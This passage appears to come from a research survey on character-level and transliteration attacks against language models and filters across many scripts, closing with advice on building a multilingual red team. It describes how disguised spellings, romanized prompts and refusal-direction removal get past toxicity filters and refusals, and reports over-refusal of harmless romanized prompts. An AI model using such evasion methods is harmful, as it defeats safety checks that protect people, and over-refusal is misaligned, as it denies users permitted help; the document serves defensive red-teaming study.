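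Random letters also made the text harder for people. Native speakers labelled 50 Hindi and 50 Bengali sentences before and after each edit. In Bengali, their accuracy fell from 98% to 68% with random letters, from 94% to 80% with similar shapes, and from 91% to 82% with similar sounds. If native readers mislabel three in ten sentences, a model's mistakes on them are weak evidence of a vulnerability. The raters heard recordings of the sound-based edits instead of reading them, so the 82% shows that the words still sounded right, but people reading the edits might score lower.

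The comparison between languages gives little evidence that script determines how vulnerable a model is. Hindi, Marathi and Bodo all use Devanagari, yet IndicBERT was consistently more vulnerable in Hindi than in Marathi, and weakest of all in Bodo, which has little training text. Bengali and Assamese also share a script, and which was more affected depended on the task and the edit.

The Dravidian languages, including Tamil and Telugu, were the most robust. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the long words in these languages help, because one wrong character is a smaller share of the word. This is plausible, but each of the four Dravidian languages also has its own script, so the study can't separate the effects of word length and script.

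### Tibetan syllables

Tibetan syllables combine consonants, some stacked vertically, with vowel signs, and a small mark separates one syllable from the next. An attacker can therefore replace a letter, a syllable or a whole word.

The attack in Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2024), *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, replaces syllables with others that occur in similar contexts, which it finds by comparing the syllables' embeddings (vectors). On news headlines averaging 16 syllables, changing an average of 1.6 syllables cut the accuracy of CINO-base, a model for minority languages in China, from 67.3% to 30.9%. But syllables that occur in similar contexts can differ in meaning. In English, *north* and *south* have very similar vectors, and swapping them would mislead a reader as well as a model.

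The reported success rates can also be misleading. On a sentiment task with 1,000 texts and two labels, the attack's success rate against CINO-base was 63.8%, although accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 51.9%. The success rate most likely counts every changed label, including wrong answers that became right. If so, about 431 right answers became wrong and 207 wrong answers became right. The success rate for turning right answers wrong would be 431 out of 743, or 58%.

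A later attack, *TSCheater* (Cao, Gesang and colleagues, 2024), replaces syllables with ones that look similar. It draws 18,833 syllables as images, measures how closely each pair matches, and substitutes only close matches. On the headlines, it lowered CINO-base's accuracy by 56 points, compared with 36 for the vector-based attack, while changing about half as many letters.

People accepted 226 headlines from the lookalike attack and 89 from the vector-based one, but these totals don't establish that the lookalike texts are easier to read. The 226 combines two versions of the lookalike attack, one replacing syllables and one replacing words. The syllable version produced 90 acceptable headlines, almost the same as the vector-based attack. A filter on edit size, applied before the human ratings, may also have removed many of the vector-based attack's most readable texts.

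The accepted texts make a better test than the raw attacks. CINO-large, which the attackers hadn't targeted when they made these texts, labelled 60.9% of the accepted sentiment texts correctly, compared with 77.6% of the full clean test set. The two sets contain different texts, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much the attacks reduce accuracy. The paper suggests that the lookalike method could also work in Devanagari, which is plausible, but its experiments cover only Tibetan.

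### Chinese shapes and sounds

Most Chinese characters combine smaller parts, which a writer can write separately. The character 树 ("tree") becomes 木又寸, which a reader can recombine. A writer can also replace a character with one that looks similar or sounds the same. For example, 图输馆 sounds the same as 图书馆 ("library"), although its middle character means "lose" or "transport". Chinese speakers can recognize the intended word by sounding it out.

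Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, tested eight disguises on 2,533 toxic posts. GPT-4o-mini identified the toxic words, and a program disguised them. The team discarded sentences that people rated below 3 on a readability scale of 1 to 5, then tested how well nine models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, detected the toxic posts. The table averages their detection rates for the five disguises that use only Chinese characters.

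| Edit to the toxic words | Readability | Toxic posts detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86% |
| Same-sound characters | 4.2 | 51% |
| Similar shapes | 3.7 | 69% |
| Split characters | 3.5 | 69% |
| Characters in a different order | 3.8 | 77% |
| Traditional instead of Simplified characters | 4.5 | 90% |

Replacing characters with others that sound the same is the most worrying edit here. It did by far the most damage, and readers found the resulting text clearer than text with split characters or similar-looking substitutes. Each type of edit changed about 28% of the characters, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference.

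Replacing Simplified characters with Traditional ones slightly raised the detection rate. The models handle both forms well, and they may have treated a Traditional word in a Simplified sentence as a sign of a harmful post. That would be a poor kind of robustness if it also led them to flag harmless posts.

The language of the instructions also mattered. GPT-4o caught 49% of the posts with same-sound characters when the instructions were in Chinese, but 21% when they were in English. Its detection rate on unedited posts fell only from 81% to 77%. A company that writes its moderation instructions in English could therefore get nearly normal results on unedited Chinese posts and miss most of those with same-sound characters.

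*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared every edited post with its original. The models sorted posts into four groups: attacks on social groups, other abuse, harmless posts and posts too unclear to judge. Across twelve models and 176,916 comparisons, 24.3% of the labels that were right for the original posts became wrong after the edits. The share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other posts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points.

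Overall accuracy fell by only five points, even though the models lost 24.3% of their right answers. In a smaller, balanced subset, the models labelled about 65% of the clean posts correctly. If that holds for the full set, those losses would lower accuracy by about 16 points, so wrong answers that became right must have raised it by about 11. Many answers may therefore have changed because the models are unstable on borderline posts. Even when the edits left the important words alone, 18.4% of the right answers changed. Two annotators also often disagreed about the labels, which suggests that many posts were borderline. Running the models twice on the clean posts would show how many answers change without any edit.

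The study also built characters out of parts from other scripts. For example, 加 ("add") consists of 力 and 口, which look much like the Japanese katakana カロ. People recovered the intended character from 99% of all the edited forms, and usually preferred borrowed parts to ordinary splitting. The models did worse with borrowed parts, keeping 76.2% of their right answers on the balanced subset, compared with 83.6% after ordinary splitting.

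The earlier finding that Chinese characters have very few lookalikes counted only single code points that can replace a single character, so it left out pairs such as カロ. A defence that maps one lookalike to one original also misses these pairs.

Ordinary splitting became the harder edit when the text was shown as an image. Models that accept images kept 78.1% of their right answers with ordinary splitting and 80.7% with borrowed parts. A warning that the text might contain disguised characters helped by only one or two points.

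### Training a filter on disguised text

Training on a few disguised examples can make a filter look much better than it is. After Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on ten examples, its detection rate for split characters rose from 59% to 98%, but the share of harmless posts it flagged also rose, from 2.7% to 30.6%.

The model also hadn't learned to read the disguised text. Human reviewers checked its explanations for text with split characters and found that it had misunderstood the text in about 74% of cases. It seems to have learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of abuse, and this would penalize anyone who writes playfully or in dialect.

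Putting ten examples in the instructions instead gave a better trade-off. Detection of split characters rose to 87% and false alarms only to 4.0%, but the model still misinterpreted 73% of the disguises that people checked. A tester should therefore make the same edits to harmless posts and ask the model to write out its interpretation of the text.

### What translation can and can't produce

In *Beyond English and Evasion*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026) argue that translation can't produce the disguises Chinese speakers use, because these depend on the writing system and knowledge of internet culture. Their benchmark, ChiSafe-PAS, has 1,897 prompts on self-harm and violence, drugs and illegal trade, fraud, and satire. A native speaker who is active on Chinese social media wrote all of them by hand.

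The benchmark also specifies the right kind of response for 1,544 prompts: refuse, steer the user towards help or suitable context, or answer. It can therefore test whether a model refuses too much as well as too little.

No English sentence would lead a translator to write 木又寸 for "tree", but a tester can translate a prompt first and then have a program split the characters, much as the two toxicity studies did with Chinese posts. A program is much worse at choosing the disguise a real person would choose, or at inventing slang, so there is a strong case for using native writers for those tasks.

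Character-level edits appear in only about 14% of the benchmark's 480 prompts about self-harm and violence, the one subject with a published breakdown. Of the 480, 34 use pinyin, 20 use misspellings, same-sound characters or similar shapes, and 15 break up words with punctuation. Another 103 rely on a polite or curious tone, and 123 have little or no disguise. Split characters feature prominently in the argument but have no category of their own.

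Zaghouani and colleagues leave testing models to later work. Those tests should include an undisguised version of each prompt as a baseline and report results for each subject separately. A refusal is the correct response to all 501 prompts about drugs and illegal trade, so a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on them.

### Korean blocks, rearranged and respelled

Korean travellers sometimes disguise their online reviews so that other Koreans can read them but translation software can't. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected such reviews from sites including Agoda and Google Maps and turned the disguise patterns into rules for a dataset called KOTOX.

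One rule reorders the syllable blocks within each word but keeps the first and last in place. The phrase 오랜만에 외국여행 ("a trip abroad after a long time") becomes 오만랜에 외여국행. A Korean reader can usually put the blocks back in order.

Another rule is to spell words as they sound. For example, 할아버지 ("grandfather") becomes 하라버지, which is pronounced the same. On a Korean keyboard, the only difference is one missing letter, the silent ㅇ, but the edit changes two of the word's four blocks. It therefore counts as one edit in a budget measured in letters and two in a budget measured in blocks. Unicode normalization can't reverse it because both spellings consist of ordinary blocks.

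Native speakers can read even heavily disguised text. Three of them restored 500 KOTOX samples, each with two to four kinds of disguise. Their versions scored 82 out of 100 on chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters match the original. GPT-4.1 scored 53 on the test set after seeing five examples. Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 36 even after training on KOTOX.

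The effect on toxicity filters depended heavily on their training. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed toxic texts and false alarms into one number.

| Filter | Additional training | Clean Korean | Disguised Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, multilingual | None | 79.3 | 56.8 |
| XLM-R, multilingual | Clean Korean | 95.1 | 53.7 |
| XLM-R, multilingual | Disguised Korean | 96.3 | 89.6 |
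| HateBERT, English | None | 36.6 | 36.3 |

Training on clean Korean made the multilingual filter much better at ordinary posts and slightly worse at disguised ones. A developer who tested only clean text would have seen the large improvement and missed the decline. Training on disguised text raised both scores, without the many false alarms seen in the Chinese experiment. KOTOX has thousands of training examples rather than ten, and it includes disguised versions of harmless sentences as well as toxic ones, so a filter can't identify toxic text by strange spelling alone.

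HateBERT's score hardly changes because the model couldn't read the Korean text even before it was edited. If the reported F1 score is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, a filter that gave every text the same label would score about 33 on a balanced set.

These scores don't isolate the effect of rearranged blocks, because every text mixes several edits. Lee and colleagues do report error rates for texts containing each kind of edit, using HateBERT trained on KOTOX. The rate was 35% for texts with rearranged blocks or altered spacing, 27% for those with sound-based spelling, and 36% for those with added symbols and emojis. Symbols such as hearts and brackets can be added to text in any script, and texts containing them had an error rate at least as high as texts with the edits specific to Korean.

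### Japanese kana and kanji

Japanese writers can spell the same word in different scripts. "Water" is usually written 水, a Chinese character (*kanji* in Japanese), but it can also be written みず in hiragana or ミズ in katakana. Children learn hiragana first, and books for learners print it beside difficult kanji, so nearly every reader can understand a kanji word rewritten in hiragana. Long passages of hiragana are slow to read because they lack word breaks and many words sound alike. For example, はし can mean "bridge", "chopsticks" or "edge".

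A filter can't safely treat a switch between Japanese scripts as a sign of an attack, because people ordinarily write "child" as 子供, 子ども or こども, depending on taste. Normalization leaves all three spellings unchanged.

To connect the spellings, a model may need to have learned how a kanji is pronounced, because the shape doesn't show this. *EXECUTE* (2025) asked models to convert kanji into hiragana. They generally understood the task but made mistakes. *YOMI-Bench* (2026) tested whether models recognize the right reading of a kanji. Most of the models built for Japanese scored around 70% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Most models did worse when a kanji's reading depended on its context. Some models that could identify the readings still did badly when they had to use them to pick words that rhyme.

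This makes an attack through kana plausible, but it doesn't show that one works. Common words appear in hiragana often enough for a model to learn their meaning directly. In the nearest test, by Mibayashi and Ohshima, replacing a kanji word with another that is pronounced the same did little harm, but that test didn't involve kana.

A direct test would be easy to build. The tester could rewrite the key words of each question in hiragana, ask Japanese readers to confirm that the meaning is still clear, and compare the model's answers to the two versions. The tester could use the same pairs of spellings to check whether a filter that blocks a word in kanji also blocks it in kana.

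### The missing English controls

Some of these edits have an English counterpart. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) defines several disguises for both English and Chinese. One replaces an English letter with a Greek or German lookalike, and another replaces it with a pair of characters that resembles it. The Chinese equivalent of the second is to split a character into its parts. A sound-based disguise replaces an English word with the one closest in pronunciation, so *night* could become *knight*.

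The match is only approximate. Mandarin has roughly 1,300 different syllables, counting tones, for many thousands of characters, so an attacker can usually choose from several characters with the same sound. Most English words have no exact homophone. Arabic dots and Polish marks have no close English equivalent, so the best control for them would be an ordinary English misspelling that readers understand as easily as the edited Arabic or Polish text.

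None of the experiments in the table below included an English version of the edit. They also used different tasks, models and measures, so the sizes of the effects can't be used to rank the scripts. For example, a 56-point drop for a small Tibetan classifier and a 35-point drop for nine large models reading Chinese don't show which script is more exposed. The useful comparisons are within a single study, such as dropped marks against keyboard errors in Polish.

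| Script | Edit | Largest or clearest measured effect | English control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin (Polish) | Marks dropped | 21.9% of Llama's right answers on contract clauses became wrong | No, only other Polish edits |
| Arabic | Letter replaced by a lookalike, usually with different dots | BERT's accuracy on news topics fell from 90.0% to 67.5% | No |
| Arabic | Letter replaced by one with a similar sound | CAMeLBERT's accuracy fell by 31% | No |
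| Nine Indic scripts | Letter replaced by one with a similar sound | IndicBERT's accuracy on sentiment fell from 93.7% to 27.6% | No, only random letters in the same languages |
| Tibetan | Syllable replaced by a lookalike | CINO-base's accuracy on headlines fell by 56 points | No, only other Tibetan attacks |
| Chinese | Same-sound characters | Average detection of toxic posts fell from 86% to 51% | No, only other Chinese edits |
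| Chinese | Parts borrowed from another script | Twelve models lost 23.8% of their right answers | No, only ordinary splitting |
| Korean | Rearranged blocks mixed with other disguises | XLM-R's F1 score fell from 95.1 to 53.7 | No |
| Japanese | Kanji switched to kana | No direct measurement | No |

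## Rewriting a language in another script

Rewriting text in another script is the extreme case of a character-level attack, because it replaces every letter. For example, the Hindi पानी ("water") becomes *paani* in Latin script. The two versions share no code points, but a person who knows Hindi and both scripts can read either.

Millions of people write their language in Latin letters every day, often because they are easier to type. Arabic speakers romanize their language as Arabizi, which uses digits for some sounds that Latin letters lack. Annotators for *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) described Latin script as dominant in informal writing that mixes Hindi and English. Spelling is irregular, and *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) points out that the Urdu word for "what"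 can be written *kia*, *kya* or *keeya*. Because romanized text is so common, a service can't treat it as a sign of an attack.

Some languages lose more information than others when they change script. Serbian loses almost nothing, but Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre (2026) warn in their survey, *Scripts Through Time*, that Chinese loses a lot. In pinyin without tone marks, 书 ("book") and 输 ("lose") both become *shu*, so the reader has to work out the word from context.

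### The Minionese benchmark

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after a change of script. They took 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a widely used English set, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each with a similar structure and length. The benchmark covers 18 languages and rewrites each pair in four ways:

- Plain translation puts the whole prompt into the target language.
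- Code-switching translates only the words that make the prompt harmful and leaves the rest in English.
- Transliteration translates the prompt and then changes its script.
- "Translationese" translates the prompt, translates it back into English, and translates it again.

This gives 55,440 prompts. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that a model did not refuse, for four cases where the paper gives both figures.

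| Language | Model | Plain translation | After the script step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Aya | 14% | 98% |
| Hindi | Llama | 15% | 99% |
| Yoruba | Qwen | 75% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | Qwen | 90% | 0% |

Romanized Chinese reached 97% on Llama and romanized Arabic 84% on Aya, while French in Cyrillic letters scored 0% on both Aya and Qwen.

The Korean and Hindi results are the most striking, with a jump of more than 80 points. The same translation program produced both versions of each prompt, so the change of script probably explains the jump.

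### Script or resource level

Ifebi and colleagues conclude that a language's script, rather than its resource level, determines how well transliteration works as an attack. The benchmark is poorly suited to showing this because it transliterates only six of its 18 languages from another script into Latin: Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian. It transliterates French and Spanish into Cyrillic. The other ten, including Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic, already use Latin letters.

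The six romanized languages all belong to the upper three of the benchmark's four resource tiers, and every language in the lowest tier uses Latin script. The difference between high and low success rates could therefore come from either script or resource level. Testing a low-resource language with a non-Latin script, such as Amharic, would help separate the two.

The Scottish Gaelic result is hard to believe. The language already uses Latin letters, so romanizing it should change little except its accents, and that is unlikely to cut a success rate from 90% to 0%. A fault in the conversion or the scoring seems more likely. Yoruba would lose more information, since its marks distinguish many words, but a fall from 75% to 0% is still suspicious.

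French isn't a fair comparison either. The program replaced letters one by one, so *groupe* became *гроупе*, with a letter for the silent *e* and two for the single sound *ou*. It also left *à* in Latin script. Few people write French like this, whereas romanized Hindi is very common online.

Russian is a counterexample to the script explanation. It has its own script and plenty of training text, yet Ifebi and colleagues report that romanized Russian got past Qwen's refusals 48 percentage points less often than English did.

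That figure has its own problems. The paper reports scores 38 points below Qwen's English baseline for Yoruba and 44 points below it for Scottish Gaelic. If both languages scored 0%, the baseline would have to be 38% based on Yoruba and 44% based on Scottish Gaelic. The Russian figure requires a baseline of at least 48%. Qwen has only one English baseline, so the three changes can't all be right.

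A baseline that high would also be odd because, according to the paper, the model mostly refuses in the top resource tier, which includes English. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested the same Qwen model on 200 AdvBench requests and found that it refused 99% of them in English. A non-refusal rate of about 1% can't fall by 38 points. Readers would be unwise to rely on any of these changes until the authors explain how they calculated them.

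### What the models did instead of refusing

Minionese counts an attack as successful if WildGuard, the judge model, doesn't label the answer a refusal. Ifebi and colleagues first remove garbled answers, but the two labels, refusal and non-refusal, don't show whether the tested model understood the question. A fluent answer to the wrong question therefore counts as a success, while "I don't understand" could be labeled a refusal, which would lower the success rate.

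Bin Safi's experiment shows how much this matters. It covers ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and three kinds of rewriting:

- Arabic into Arabizi
- Hindi into ITRANS, a fixed scheme for spelling Devanagari on a plain Latin keyboard
- English into Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits

The table gives the average outcome for harmful requests.

| Written form | Refused | Off topic | Unusable | On topic |
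|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Arabizi | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Hindi in Devanagari | 92.5% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Hindi in ITRANS | 31.8% | 57.5% | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| Ordinary English | 98.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Leetspeak | 47.8% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Arabizi would have a success rate of about 75% under the Minionese rule, but only 5% of the answers addressed the request, a slightly smaller share than in Arabic script. Specific, usable harmful content appeared in 1% of all 12,000 answers, and in no more than 4.5% for any combination of model and rewriting.

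Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies. It refused 9% of the ITRANS requests, so 91% would count as successes, close to the 99% in Minionese. But only about 25% of its answers were on topic. The two studies may have spelled Hindi differently, but most of the Minionese successes could well be off topic too.

The models' answers in Bin Safi's tests were limited to 96 tokens, and harmful details might have come later. When some of the models were retested with a limit of 256 tokens, at most 4% of answers contained specific harmful content for any combination of model and rewriting. The judge also agreed less with human annotators on Hindi than on Arabic or English.

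### Understanding that the model doesn't use

Bin Safi found that the models can often read romanized text when asked directly, even though their off-topic answers suggest otherwise. In one test, the model was given a rewritten request and four similarly worded possible meanings. Each question appeared four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, because small models tend to pick one letter more than the others. Qwen3 4B chose correctly in 78.5% of the Arabizi trials, where guessing would give 25%, yet it refused only about 5% of the same kind of request.

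Choosing from four options is easier than reading a request unaided, and a model might pick the right one by matching similar sounds. Bin Safi therefore repeated the test with the options in English. The five models scored between 47.0% and 75.5%, still well above chance.

The models also didn't reliably refuse requests they understood. They refused 18.0% of the requests whose meaning they had identified and 8.1% of the others.

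Having the model decode the text first increased refusals in eleven of fifteen combinations of model and rewriting. Bin Safi asked each model to rewrite the request in the language's usual script, then sent the result back as a new request. On ITRANS, Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%, compared with 100% for the original Devanagari. The gains were smaller in Arabizi, partly because its spelling is ambiguous and the models decoded it less accurately. A service could use this as a defence, but it depends on the model decoding the request correctly.

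A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model understands the prompts either. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested five models on harmful and harmless Arabizi prompts. Llama 3 8B refused 83.8% of the harmful prompts but also 49.6% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5 7B refused 30.0% and 8.3%, respectively. Extra safety training in standard Arabic raised all five models' refusal rates on harmful Arabizi prompts, but none reached 90%.

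These rates are approximate because the judge was right about only 77.5% of the Arabizi answers that people checked. Minionese includes the harmless counterparts needed for the same comparison, but its published success rates cover only the harmful prompts. Its 0% scores could therefore reflect a model that refuses any unusual text.

### Why the refusal might not trigger

Ifebi and colleagues also looked inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in space. The researchers averaged the points for English prompts that the model refused and for those that it answered. The line from one average to the other is the refusal direction, *r*. In their account, the model refuses a prompt with internal state *h* when:

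*r · h > threshold*

The product on the left measures how far the state extends in the refusal direction. A harm signal of strength 1 contributes 0.87 to the product if it points 30 degrees away from the refusal direction, but only 0.09 if it points 85 degrees away. In the second case, the model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, because the signal is too weak in the refusal direction.

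The other possibility is that the model has no usable harm signal. In that case, harmful and harmless prompts look much the same internally, so nothing can trigger a refusal.

To distinguish the two, Ifebi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the models' internal states. They scored the classifiers by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was at least 0.85 for languages in the top three tiers, including some whose prompts often got past refusals, which fits the weak-signal account. For Yoruba and Zulu, it approached 0.5 in the later layers, which suggests that little or no harm signal was left.

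The paper also attributes the success of romanized prompts to the missing signal. However, its plots of how well harmful and harmless prompts separate use only plain translations, so they don't show the effect of changing the script. The researchers also didn't test the explanation more directly by strengthening the signal to see whether refusals returned.

Bin Safi's results make a missing signal less likely to be the whole explanation for romanized text, since a model that can identify a request's meaning has at least some of the information it needs. Bin Safi also removed the Arabic refusal direction from Gemma 2 9B, which turned all 17 of the Arabizi refusals tested into compliance, while removing a random direction changed none. The usual refusal mechanism therefore works on Arabizi when something triggers it.

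The same model read Leetspeak well and refused most harmful requests written in it. Removing the English refusal direction overturned only 12 of 41 such refusals, so they seem to rely partly on something else. One mechanism probably doesn't explain every kind of rewriting.

### Latin script inside the model

These failures are surprising because models seem to use Latin script internally even when they write in another script. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) examined this with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate states into the words it would produce if it stopped at that layer. When Llama 2 7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, pieces of the romanized *darwaza* appeared in layers 20 to 29, before the word appeared in Devanagari. The same pattern appeared in other languages, though only at some steps.

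*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) found that Latin also behaves like a default script for model output. The study examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the activity of five heads from a Devanagari prompt to its romanized version made every answer switch to Devanagari. Copying in the other direction switched the answer to Latin script on 77% of prompts. Disabling ten heads made 20% of the Devanagari answers switch to Latin script, but no Latin answers switched to Devanagari.

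Larger models may also connect the scripts more closely. In the Serbian experiment, Karne found that the overlap between the internal features for Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.65 in the largest. The overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

None of this guarantees that a model will refuse a romanized request. The work on Latin script as a default mostly concerns how models produce text, but an attack depends on how they read it. If a model recognizes the same meaning in both scripts but its safety training doesn't carry over, that recognition might even help an attacker. Jayakumar and colleagues raise this concern about safeguards trained on formal scripts.

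### English in Cyrillic letters

A newer model can read even a spelling that was probably rare in its training data. *CyrillicQA* (Thureck and Rüdian, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 790 English questions about common misconceptions, each with two possible answers. It presented the questions in normal spelling, in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), and in Cyrillic letters that followed the English pronunciation.

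| Spelling | Correct answers | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 91.1% | 4.07 |
| IPA | 90.5% | 1.19 |
| Cyrillic | 82.9% | 2.14 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the Cyrillic spelling lowered the model's above-chance score by about 20%. The phonetic alphabet lowered it by less than 2%, even though text in that alphabet needed the most tokens. Splitting text into many tokens therefore can't by itself explain the loss in Cyrillic.

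Some of that loss may come from the conversion. The Cyrillic version merges sounds that English keeps apart, so *Darth* becomes *Дарт*, which is also how *dart* would be spelled. A test with a reversible spelling would show how much of the loss comes from the script itself. GPT-5.2 may also have seen the questions during training, which would make them easier to recognize in any spelling.

The experiment covers only English and measures correct answers, not refusals. Still, its results make it risky to assume that an unusual script will stop a leading model from understanding a harmful request.

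### Refusals in larger and commercial models

Romanization also weakens safety in some commercial models, though less than the Minionese figures suggest. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 1,351 unsafe or offensive prompts in Bangla script and in romanized form. A response counted as appropriate if it refused a harmful request or usefully answered a prompt that was merely offensive. The average share of appropriate responses fell from 78.3% in Bangla script to 68.0% in romanized form. The share fell from 87.3% to 80.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 72.7% to 62.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but only from 80.1% to 76.9% for Gemma 4 31B.

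The same models did worse as filters, labelling 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in romanized form. Llama Guard 3, a model built for filtering, did slightly better on romanized prompts, missing 51.8% of the unsafe ones compared with 57.3% in Bangla script. Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on both scripts, and it missed under 1% of unsafe prompts in either. That is encouraging, but the same program romanized both the training and test prompts, so the classifier may do worse on the irregular spellings people use.

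*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports larger effects at an earlier step. Each harmful request came with a link, and the researchers recorded how often the model agreed to fetch the page.

| Model | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, ITRANS | Chinese characters | Pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 67.2% | 23.6% | 81.0% |
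| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 76.3% | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 47.0% | 43.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.9% | 88.5% | 64.2% | 91.5% |

A model can fetch a page without giving a harmful answer. These models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless English requests, so a model that can't understand a romanized request may open the link as usual. The increases are still a concern because a refusal at this step would have stopped the request before the model saw any harmful material.

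Other results point in the opposite direction. *IndicJR* (2026), a benchmark for twelve South Asian languages, found that attacks succeeded less often with romanized or mixed text when models had to answer in a fixed format, as Kabir and colleagues note. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, found that models, including frontier models, labeled Roman Urdu data more consistently than data in Urdu script. The study used different datasets for the two scripts, so this result is only suggestive.

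Newer models still have some trouble with this kind of writing. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had average scores about 5 to 8 points lower on instructions that mixed English with romanized Indian languages than on English instructions. Mixing languages may explain part of that drop. Most of the models tested also scored below 50% at detecting toxic text written this way.

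None of these experiments measures how often the leading models of late 2026 refuse harmful romanized requests, or what they produce when they don't. Reading romanized text better could help such a model recognize more harmful requests, but also fulfill them better. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in Bin Safi's study, showed both effects. It refused 74% of the harmful Arabizi requests, far more than most of the smaller models, but also had the highest share of on-topic Arabizi answers (14%) and of answers with specific harmful content (4%).

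## Building a multilingual red team

A red team planning to test character-level attacks has to decide which scripts to cover, who will write the edits, and how much of the output people will check. Choosing the scripts first makes sense because that choice determines whom to hire.

### Choosing the scripts

The service's own records are the best place to start. They show which languages people write in and which script they use for each. Many Hindi speakers, for example, will be typing in Latin letters.

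Choosing languages by number of speakers alone gives poor coverage of writing systems. By most counts, about half of the ten most widely spoken languages use Latin script, and none uses Hangul, kana, Thai or Ethiopic. A team that picked those ten would test Latin letters repeatedly but never test changing a letter inside a Korean syllable block. It's better to include at least one script of each kind the service handles, then fill the remaining places with the scripts that have the most users.

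An attacker can also write in any script the model reads, even one the service doesn't support. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a contest in which people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), the apps tended to leak data faster in languages they weren't tuned for. One participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get the data in English, while one simple question worked immediately in Khmer. This is weak evidence about the size of the gap, because it's a single case and the two successful attacks used different wording. Still, a team testing only in English would have missed how easy the attack was in Khmer.

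One or two places on the red team should go to people who read scripts that the service doesn't officially support. If the service is supposed to reject messages in those scripts, they can check that it does.

### The coverage grid

The grid below shows three of the five families of edits for an invented service with users in ten scripts. The other two, lookalike and invisible characters, apply in principle to every row.

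| Script | Example language | Typing errors | The script's own edits | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | Serbian | Wrong key | Marks dropped | Cyrillic |
| Cyrillic | Russian | Wrong key | Words respelled by sound | Latin |
| Arabic | Arabic | Wrong key | Dots changed or vowel marks added | Latin (Arabizi) |
| Devanagari | Hindi | Wrong key | Vowel sign of the wrong length | Latin |
| Tamil | Tamil | Wrong key | Letter with a similar sound | Latin |
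| Thai | Thai | Wrong key | Tone mark left out | Latin |
| Ethiopic | Amharic | Wrong keystroke within a syllable | Letter with the same sound | Latin |
| Hangul | Korean | Wrong letter within a block | Blocks rearranged | Latin |
| Kana and Han | Japanese | Wrong word picked from the list | Kanji written in kana | Latin |
| Han | Chinese | Wrong word picked from the list | Same-sound or split characters | Latin (pinyin) |

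A table of ten scripts and five attack families has 50 cells, some of which may have to stay empty. For example, a lookalike edit that changes only a digit in a Korean sentence shouldn't fill the lookalike cell for Korean, because it leaves the Korean characters unchanged.

Each cell also needs results for harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones in subject, length and wording. For example, a question about storing a medicine safely could be paired with one about misusing it. The team should edit corresponding words in both prompts, so that it can tell whether a filter reacts to the meaning or just to odd spelling.

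Here are invented results for one cell. The team started with 353 harmful prompts that the model refuses in clean form.

| Prompts | Fulfilled | Refused | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, clean | 0 | 353 | 0 |
| Harmful, edited | 35 | 212 | 106 |
| Harmless, clean | 340 | 8 | 5 |
| Harmless, edited | 230 | 40 | 83 |

The attack overturned 35 of 353 refusals, or about 10%. The model also misunderstood 30% of the edited harmful prompts and 24% of the edited harmless ones. Much of its apparent safety therefore comes from failing to understand prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 8 to 40, so ordinary people who write this way would be refused five times as often.

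### Writers, readers and annotators

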